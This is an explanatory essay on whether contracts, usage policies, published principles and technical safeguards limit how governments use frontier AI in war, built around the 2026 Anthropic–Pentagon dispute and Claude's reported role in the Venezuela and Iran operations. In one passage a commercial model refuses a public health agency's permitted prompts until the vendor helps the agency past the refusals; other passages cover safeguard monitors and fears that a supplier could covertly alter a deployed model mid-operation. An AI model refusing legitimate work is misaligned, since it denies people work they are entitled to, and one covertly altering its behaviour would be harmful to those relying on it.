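# Can Contracts and Published Principles Limit How Governments Use Frontier AI in War?

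## What can limit a government's use of a company's AI in war?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of these models, and armed forces have begun using them in war. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, cites press reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model, Claude, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the 2026 war with Iran.

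Unlike the maker of an artillery shell, the developer of a language model may keep some control over it after supplying it to a government. The developer may still run the model on its own computers, update it, or screen what users ask of it. Some developers also attach conditions. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) on condition that nobody use it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop those restrictions, and the government excluded the company as a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products endanger government systems.

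Conditions like these are less unusual than the quarrel made them seem. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors restrict the government's use of their products "all the time". It is much less clear whether such a condition still has any effect when the customer is an army at war.

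### How a model reaches a military

The simplest way to set limits is a direct agreement between the company and the government. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In May 2026 it announced eight more for its classified networks, with SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" but includes almost no other detail about the terms. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was still asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for the text of the agreements.

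A military can also use a model through another company's product. Palantir sells the Pentagon the Maven Smart System, software for military intelligence and targeting, which included Claude until 2026. The military's contract is with Palantir, the "prime contractor", and the developer's terms are in a separate agreement between the two companies. A soldier using Maven may therefore be working under terms that the developer never negotiated with the government.

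Government clouds are a third route. Amazon, for instance, offers models in data centres it runs for top-secret work. The routes overlap. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, quotes a report by the news site Semafor that officials had Claude on their screens during the January 2026 seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, because both Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's platform offered it.

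Last, some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A military with enough hardware can download the weights and run the model privately. The developer can cite its licence, but it cannot monitor how the military uses the model or cut off access.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) suggests that a company can lose this control even if it keeps its weights secret. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, the versions of Claude made for national security customers, through partner platforms since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into the deployed model and no direct view of what the Pentagon did with it. This left Anthropic with little more ability to police a rule than a developer that has published its weights. OpenAI says that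 under its own Pentagon deal, it serves the model only from the cloud and runs the screening software itself. A company's ability to police its rules therefore depends more on who operates the model than on who owns it.

Purchasing law also matters, because it decides whose terms the parties start from. When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the vendor's standard conditions are the default. AI features added to existing office software fall under the software's existing licence. The $200 million agreements of 2025 were "other transactions", flexible deals outside the main federal procurement rules in which the parties negotiate their own terms. Agreed terms may not last. Experts at the University of Oxford note that the administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025. Six months later Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the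 department's AI contracts within 180 days. Such a clause lets the government use a model for every purpose the law permits.

### Six kinds of limit

Several limits can apply to the same model at once. They differ a good deal in who can rewrite them.

| Kind of limit | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or statute | States; a legislature | The same bodies, slowly | Courts and legislatures; other states, weakly |
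| Government policy | A ministry or its head | The ministry, alone | Commanders, government lawyers, inspectors |
| Contract term | Supplier and customer | Both together, though the government can usually end the deal alone | Either party, mostly afterwards |
| Usage policy | Supplier | Supplier, unless a contract fixes the text | Supplier, if a contract takes the policy in |
| Published principle | A company or government | Its author, alone | Nobody directly; staff, customers and voters can press |
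| Technical safeguard | Usually the developer | Whoever controls the running system | The software, while it runs |

Treaties and statutes have the most authority, but they offer little that is specific to AI. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research, which have binding, if imperfect, international regimes. Warren told Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. General law still applies, including the law of war (the international rules on conduct in armed conflict) and, for surveillance, the Fourth Amendment.

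Government policy ranks below statute. The main American example is Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People inside the Pentagon have to follow it, but the Pentagon wrote it and can revise it. Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to do so.

A usage policy is a supplier's list of what customers may and may not do, and it binds them only if their contract includes it. Anthropic wrote a looser policy for the Pentagon than for the public, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but keeping the two bans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called that policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

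Published principles are weaker still, even when they are detailed. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" instructing Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the company wrote it for its general-access models, and told *TIME* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The constitution therefore played no part in the company's dispute with the Pentagon, as Abiri observes, and any limits came from the contract.

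Technical safeguards, by contrast, don't depend on anyone obeying them. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or run classifiers, which are smaller programs that scan the traffic and block some of it. The commercial version of Claude has both. Claude Gov had some of the training but only a stripped-down monitor, which could not intervene and recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read.

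According to the court record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model of Claude in 2025 when it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to get the model to answer. A company's limit did block a government user in this case, but the user was a civilian agency, and the block was accidental and came from the software rather than a contract.

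### What it means to constrain

To "constrain" a use can mean anything from making it impossible to making it embarrassing, and much of the argument over the Anthropic case arises because people mean different ends of that range. Separating the term into five observable effects helps. Suppose a supplier's contract forbids an army from letting a model pick targets without human review.

A company's ban on a military use of its AI prevents that use if the army wanted to go ahead and could have, but did not. The ban delays the use if the army has to wait for a new model, a new contract or a legal opinion. It makes the use less effective or more expensive if the army goes ahead with a worse model or pays to rebuild its software around another supplier. It exposes the use if people outside the chain of command find out about it. It provides a remedy if a court or another body can order the army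 to stop or to pay.

Prevention is the hardest of these to establish, because it depends on whether the army would otherwise have done what was banned. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that to the company's knowledge its two bans had not been a barrier to the military's adoption of its models. He meant this as reassurance, but it also means that Anthropic knew of no important use that the bans had stopped.

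The other effects are easier to see, though they do not always reach the people one might expect. The public health agency's trouble with Claude was a delay. In August 2026 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, which gave the company a remedy for the government's retaliation but did nothing for people harmed by a military use of Claude. A government's acceptance of a company's terms can even reduce exposure. David Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, argues that the public learned more about the administration's approach to military AI from the dispute than it would have if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms.

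### The sceptical argument

Sceptics hold that official designations, contracts and corporate commitments all stop constraining a military once it needs the tool. Tillipman (2026) makes the most careful version of this argument in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. She argues that the government is often the only interpreter of what is lawful at the moment of use. A contractor who disagrees can start a dispute, but it takes months or years to resolve. The contractor could instead terminate the contract, but that means withdrawing the whole product after the offending use has already happened. Even termination may not be possible. She cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

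Competition is perhaps the hardest part of the sceptical case to answer. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that at least one rival would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". A supplier that refuses to allow a use may keep its own model out of it without stopping the government from using a rival's model instead.

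Thompson argues more bluntly that law depends on the power to enforce it, and that international law has no enforcer. If AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, he says, no state will tolerate a private company deciding how the state may use it. He also quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, on the difficulty of defining terms. A contract might permit autonomous systems only for defence, but leave unclear whether that includes defending an asset in the middle of an attack. According to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), defence officials have similarly complained that operations unfold in grey zones, where a supplier's conditions are unrealistic.

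Sceptics say the US military kept using Claude in its strikes on Iran after President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026. If so, the military put operational need ahead of even the government's own ban. Yashweer Singh concludes in The Wire's *Why Pentagon’s Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* that companies' red lines, terms of service and refusal training all proved "unenforceable" against sovereign power.

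This overstates the evidence. The government had allowed about six months to phase Claude out, so using it in the first days of the war did not clearly defy the order. Using Claude to identify targets also does not by itself breach a ban on autonomous killing if a person reviews the target and decides whether to strike. The Iran reports show how hard it is to remove a model in wartime, but not that the Pentagon broke either of Anthropic's two restrictions.

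People often add a separate argument, that companies *should not* limit a military even if they can. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote in Lawfare in February 2026 that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. Gantt agrees with Anthropic's restrictions but still thinks elected representatives should set them. Both may be right about who should decide, but that would not mean a company's limits have no effect.

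### The argument that limits still work

Rozenshtein's own *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) partly supports the other side. It describes how government surveillance relies on the cooperation of Apple, Google and Facebook, and how they check it by insisting on procedure and litigating. They could not abolish surveillance, but they could slow it and bring more of it before judges.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, applies this idea to military AI. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes national security decisions as a black box because they are secret, and AI as a second black box inside it. Congress and the courts see little, and the courts largely defer to the executive, so she looks to a wider set of actors: executive branch lawyers, inspectors general, whistleblowers, foreign allies and technology companies. None of them is a reliable check,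 but in a lecture summarised by Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, Deeks said they "sometimes have some leverage over the executive", because the executive needs things from them. An ally can withhold cooperation, and a government lawyer can object before anyone deploys a tool. Her claim is mostly that these actors can make government action harder, slower and more likely to be exposed, which could be true even if no contract ever stopped a strike.

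Some of the support for the view that suppliers can limit military use of AI comes from people who dislike that influence. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, want states to keep control of their military AI and worry that suppliers already shape it in five ways. A supplier can build its policies into the model, change the model through updates, threaten to withdraw it, or keep the customer from seeing why it behaves as it does. The fifth way is that officers get used to what a product will and won't do and start to plan around it. The paper is conceptual, and Wei and Shu measure none of these effects. Still, most of the effects don't require a lawsuit, so a sceptic who looks only at contract remedies will miss them. Tillipman, despite her doubts about contracts, accepts that controls built into the system might prevent a use when someone attempts it.

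The Pentagon's conduct is also evidence of whether supplier limits work, though it is ambiguous. Hegseth spent months trying to get rid of two such limits, which would be odd if they were worthless. He also directed the department towards models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman reads as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports plans for procurement rules that would require AI vendors to grant the government irrevocable rights of lawful use. One explanation is that the limits had some force, or that officials feared they would in a crisis. Judge Lin's explanation was that officials wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticised them. If so, the fight is weak evidence about whether the limits worked.

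Courts have split on the two designations against Anthropic. In April 2026, during the Iran war, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of them. According to MeriTalk, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Judge Lin ruled in August that the other designation was illegal. In September, the Washington court upheld the designation it had refused to suspend, which rested on a different statute, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

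## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Both lawsuits grew out of a negotiation about giving the Pentagon wider access to Claude. The two sides later filed emails, memos and sworn declarations with the US District Court for the Northern District of California, so the public record is unusually full for a dispute about military technology.

### The negotiation

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic was in good standing with the government. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July, and in August the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, arranged to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency also gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's two restrictions applied the whole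 time. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, says that as far as the company knew, the Pentagon had not objected to them.

That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, when officials told the company to drop every restriction. They wanted the new contract to let the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth made this demand department policy in January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

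From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei's arguments were mostly about how the model behaves. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On 15 January he told Michael that the limits reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess how the Pentagon runs its operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

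Judge Lin found these private exchanges consistently respectful, but the tone in public was worse. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met in Washington on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable". But he said many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon,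 the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He also wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

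### The ban and the designations

President Trump acted before the deadline. He posted on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. that Friday, and Hegseth followed on X at 5:14 p.m., according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology and said the government would not do business with the company again. But he allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply, with civil and criminal consequences, if it did not help during that period. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic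 was still to serve the Pentagon for up to six months while the department moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

Civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute lost Claude within days, while the Pentagon kept it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week.

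The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. On Monday 2 March Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, signed a four-page memo assessing Anthropic as a security risk. He wrote that a "potentially manageable" negotiation had become an unacceptable threat. He cited the company's contract terms, its supposed wish to approve operations, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and a question one of its executives had asked about a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day. Apart from a contractor's background report dated 26 February, every document the Pentagon offered in support dates from 2 March or later.

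On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Later that day Anthropic received the letters designating it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days and to write a ban on them into current and future contracts. Judge Lin dates that order to 5 March, but Anthropic dates it to 6 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court's opinion also gives 6 March, and the article puts the removal deadline at the start of September.

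### The legal power behind each measure

The Pentagon's least controversial option was to stop buying from Anthropic. As Anthropic explains, procurement rules let an agency end a contract whenever that serves the government's interest, cancel it for breach, or negotiate with a prime contractor to remove a subcontractor. In serious cases, an agency can bar a company from government work after giving it notice and a chance to respond. The July agreement sat outside the main procurement rules, so its own terms presumably governed how it could end. Anthropic contested none of this. It told the appeals court that Hegseth had cancelled the $200 million agreement, but government lawyers argued in San Francisco that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

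Trump's ban went much further, covering agencies with no military role, and he cited no statute for it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 provides a slower route to the same result. It lets the secretaries of war and homeland security and the director of national intelligence bar a supplier's products from the agencies in their charge. TechNet points out that they must first consult an interagency council and give the supplier notice and 30 days to answer, but Anthropic received no such notice.

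The government's own lawyers conceded that Hegseth's order to contractors had no statutory basis. But it could still do damage, because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could quietly pass over any company that kept dealing with Anthropic. Law firms warned clients that it might be best to reconsider the relationship, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures would affect them. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stayed in force.

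Unlike the posts, the two designations rested on statutes, which let the Pentagon exclude suppliers when there is a risk of sabotage or subversion. Section 3252 covers only national security systems, while Section 4713, part of the 2018 Act, covers information technology more broadly. Neither is as broad as Hegseth's post. The government told the appeals court that the Section 4713 designation stops contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, which would leave an aircraft maker free to use it on work for airlines. Section 4713 normally gives the supplier 30 days to respond before a decision. Hegseth skipped that step by declaring an urgent national security interest in a single sentence, without giving reasons. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier designation under this section.

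The Defense Production Act, by contrast, lets the president require companies to prioritise orders needed for national defence. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. It is much less clear whether the Act also lets the government rewrite a supplier's conditions of use, and Hegseth left that question untested by choosing the designations instead. An order under the Act might have been simple to carry out for the version of Claude that the Pentagon already had, because the two restrictions existed only in the contract and the government could have treated them as void. Applying an order to future models would have been harder, because the government would have had to compel Anthropic's staff to train them.

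### Can a supplier be both dangerous and essential?

In one meeting, Hegseth threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a security risk or to force it into service as a necessity. Judge Lin treated the two threats as strong evidence that the Pentagon did not believe its own risk assessment, and Anthropic's lawyers called them paradoxical.

They can be reconciled. An army that depends on a supplier is in danger if the supplier might withdraw, and the danger grows with the dependence. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, makes roughly this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He says that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or condition critical technology creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage". On this view, the government can reasonably try to force the supplier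 to stay, or else replace it, and a six-month transition is prudent because removing a working system overnight could be more dangerous than keeping it.

But this is a fear of losing access, and Michael warned of something worse in his memo: that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". If officials believed that, the Defense Production Act would have been a strange remedy, because it would have left them relying on models from a company they suspected of sabotage and had just coerced.

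In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. But Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. By 24 March the government had dropped this claim, and Michael was writing only about the risk from new versions. New versions from any supplier carry some risk, but the Pentagon tests each one and decides whether to install it.

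The ultimatum is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth offered to call off the designation if Anthropic signed by Friday afternoon. In court, however, government lawyers said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the department's contractual rights. If so, signing would have removed the two restrictions but not the risk of sabotage. Anthropic adds that a real saboteur would have accepted the terms without complaint.

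The timing gives a similar impression. If the Pentagon could leave Claude in its systems for 180 days, it could have taken 30 of those days to hear Anthropic's reply. Afterwards, in April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. Government lawyers argued that the continued contract talks showed the designation was not a punishment for Anthropic's public statements. That may be a fair point about motive, but it isn't evidence that anyone thought the company was a saboteur.

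More plausibly, officials worried about depending on a supplier that sets conditions, and used a power meant to guard against enemies. Such dependence is a real problem for an army even when no enemy is involved, but ordinary purchasing rules already offer ways to reduce it.

### The argument over a private veto

In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The word "veto" can describe actions as different as switching off a model during a mission, asking to approve missions one at a time, and refusing in advance to sell a product for certain purposes. Anthropic did the last of these.

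Anthropic couldn't switch off the deployed model. The evidence that it wanted to approve missions is thin and consists of two episodes. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role. Both accounts could be honest, because a company would see an exception by telephone as a concession that loosens an otherwise absolute ban, while an officer in a crisis would see having to call a software company for permission as a veto. If Anthropic did make the offer, it was a poor one, and it gave the Pentagon its best example of the company seeking to approve missions.

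In the other episode, mentioned in Michael's memo, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about the use of Claude while an operation was under way. Michael took the question as a challenge to a use that the contract clearly allowed. The government's documents do not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or the model's ability to do the task. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to this use, and Anthropic did nothing to stop it.

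The remaining disagreement, over refusal in advance, is one of principle. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* supports the government, arguing that operational control in national defence "can't rest with a private permission structure". Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming part of military systems and then keeping a veto over lawful operations. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses an army.

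One of Anthropic's three answers was that it knows what Claude can't do. This is a strong argument about autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians, and any manufacturer might give a similar warning about its product. The argument would no longer apply if the model became reliable enough. But Anthropic also said that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which is a moral objection and would still apply to a more reliable model.

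Anthropic's case on surveillance depended more on gaps in the law. Amodei told Michael that AI makes possible forms of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". An official can therefore promise to obey the law and still do much of what worries Anthropic. Filling gaps in the law is normally a job for Congress, so the charge of private lawmaking is strongest here. But a company that declines to help with something legal is not making law for anyone else.

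Anthropic's last answer was that the government could choose not to buy its model if the model didn't meet the government's needs. Its lawyer Kelly Dunbar made this argument to the appeals court in May, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. Hegseth had partly conceded the point in February when he said he had many other vendors, and OpenAI's deal supported his claim. A refusal is a weak veto if it sends the customer to a competitor. It is stronger while the customer is still switching, and Thayer's objection applies best during those months. Amodei's offer to help with the switch was a sensible response to that objection, though it did not include lifting the restrictions in the meantime.

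Nearly all the friend-of-court briefs supported Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists fifteen for the company on 22 April alone, from filers including civil liberties groups, former military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only one for the government.

The number of briefs is weak evidence about who should set limits on military AI, because many of them addressed narrower questions. Gibson Dunn (2026) describes one in which 149 former judges argued that national security creates no exception to ordinary judicial review. BCLP (2026) summarises another, filed for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, about free speech. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* grants that the Pentagon's power over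 supply chain risks "deserves serious respect", but argues that Congress attached conditions to it. Even Rozenshtein, who objects to suppliers choosing the military's missions, filed for Anthropic. A person can believe that elected officials should decide how to fight and still object to how they treated a supplier that refused their terms.

The trade associations were worried about their members, many of whom had used Claude to build products for the government and could not tell from the posts and letters whether they now had to rebuild those products. TechNet argues that if an agency can turn a disagreement over contract terms into a finding that a company endangers national security, technology firms will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk. Firms might equally conclude that it is safer to sell without conditions.

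## Did the ban or the company's limits change how AI was used in Venezuela and Iran?

American forces carried out two major operations during the contract dispute. They captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, while Amodei and Michael were still exchanging drafts, and began striking Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. Journalists have reported that Claude played a part in both operations, relying mostly on anonymous officials. The sworn evidence is stronger, but it mainly covers the contract and how Anthropic supplied the model, and includes little about how soldiers used it.

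### Venezuela and the executive's question

Semafor reported that officials had Claude on their screens during the Maduro raid, and Axios reported in February that the Pentagon had used the model in the operation. Claude's role is still unclear, because "used" could mean anything from summarising intercepted messages for one analyst to helping plan the whole raid.

The reports also don't show that anyone chose Claude specifically for the raid. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude was the first frontier model on classified American networks, supplied through Palantir and Amazon. Michael later said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". An official who wanted a language model for classified work that January would probably have had few, if any, alternatives to Claude.

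Anthropic's two restrictions, on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans, did not obviously apply to the raid, in which soldiers seized a foreign president. But press reports connect the raid with an Anthropic executive's question to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, reportedly Palantir, about the use of Claude in an operation. The account by the US District Court for the Northern District of California does not identify the operation or the supplier.

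Michael said in a declaration that the executive had questioned the "propriety" of the use, but Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it. The question had no known effect on the operation, but Michael cited it as one of his reasons for calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. He did so even though, by his own account, the contract allowed the use and the company was not enforcing a limit.

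Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so asking a contractor was one of the few ways it could learn how the Pentagon was using its model. If a customer treats such questions as hostile, a supplier will probably stop asking and will then know even less about whether anyone is following its terms.

### What Claude did in the strikes on Iran

The best official description of AI in the Iran campaign covers the Maven Smart System as a whole. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave it at a Palantir conference on 12 March. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which American unit was best placed to hit a given target, and generated plans covering the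 direction of attack and munitions. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes officers planning strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cut hours or days of work to minutes.

It is less certain how much of this work Claude did, because Maven contains many other components. The press reports that Abiri cites list intelligence assessment, target identification and battle simulation. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, a technology news site, repeats a much stronger claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

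These accounts may differ mainly in what they mean by a target. One source might describe a list of places worth an officer's attention as a thousand suggested targets, while another might consider it raw material. The *Times* account deserves more weight because its reporters spoke to officials directly, while The Decoder was relaying other outlets. But the officials had a reason to play down the model's role, since they were speaking during an inquiry into a disastrous strike.

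In both versions, people reviewed the model's suggestions before weapons were used, but neither version shows how closely they looked. A thousand suggestions in a day is about one every 86 seconds, but many officers would have been working at once, so this average can't show how long anyone spent on a single target. If reviews were very short, the campaign might have come close to what Anthropic meant by lethal autonomous warfare, even with a person approving each strike. The Pentagon has published nothing that would settle whether it did.

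### Did the military ignore the ban?

Trump banned Claude on Friday, 27 February, but the ban included a six-month phase-out, so an officer who used Claude to bomb Iran the next day was doing what the ban allowed. The popular account, that the military used Claude despite the ban, has the right dates but leaves out the phase-out.

The government seems to have left room in its ban for the war. When Hegseth announced a six-month transition, he presumably knew that strikes would begin within hours. Trump's post offered the transition to "Agencies like the Department of War" rather than to the Pentagon alone, but several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days.

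Even for civilian agencies, the ban became open to exceptions when they wanted an Anthropic product. NASA cut off at least some access to the company's services around the end of February. By mid-April, according to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, NASA was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, and the White House budget office was drawing up procedures to let other agencies use it too.

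So the start of the Iran war suggests that officials who write orders about AI will allow a tool they think they need, which supports part of the sceptical argument. It is poor evidence that soldiers disregard such orders, because officials seem to have fitted the rule to the military need before anyone had to break it.

### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon appears to have eventually stopped using Claude, which is the better test of the ban. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". In a BBC report of 5 October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

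The Pentagon was slightly late in moving its work off Claude. Trump's six months ended on 27 August and the chief information officer's 180 days at the start of September, and about a tenth of the work was still on Claude after both deadlines. This is the clearest departure from the ban in the public record, and it had much more to do with the difficulty of the migration than with defiance.

Some officials in Washington seemed ready to relent. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune". Michael responded that the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Curi (2026) concluded in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration did not fully agree about the company.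 The Pentagon and Anthropic were still deadlocked in late October.

There was at least one large exception in practice. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and belongs to the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos in April, weeks after Hegseth designated its maker, Anthropic, a security risk. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June. The government separately restricted Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, for several weeks that summer. Lifting those restrictions, which CBS News covered in *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, did not end the supply chain designation. It is unclear whether the Pentagon was including the agency's remaining Mythos users when it told the BBC that it had stopped.

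Michael said that the change had "been great", but he offered no measurements of whether removing Claude had made American forces less effective. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had led the failed negotiations and then written the memo against Anthropic, so he was unlikely to say that the replacement was a disappointment.

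An official who spoke anonymously at the same conference was less positive, saying that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official was complaining that GenAI.mil did not let people build agents or put the AI in their inboxes. A better model would not have removed those restrictions, so the two times are not a fair comparison of models.

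The Pentagon did at least end up with more suppliers. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind. If he is right, the ban pushed the department into a change it should have made anyway. Having three models will also make the next supplier's refusal less disruptive, because the department can lose one without rebuilding its software in a hurry.

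None of this reduced AI's role in targeting. Michael described the same Maven work running on different models. The ban changed who supplied the AI, and perhaps how good it was, but there is no sign that it changed what the AI was used for.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the strikes, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reported at least 168 deaths. Amnesty International later counted 156 deaths, including 120 children.

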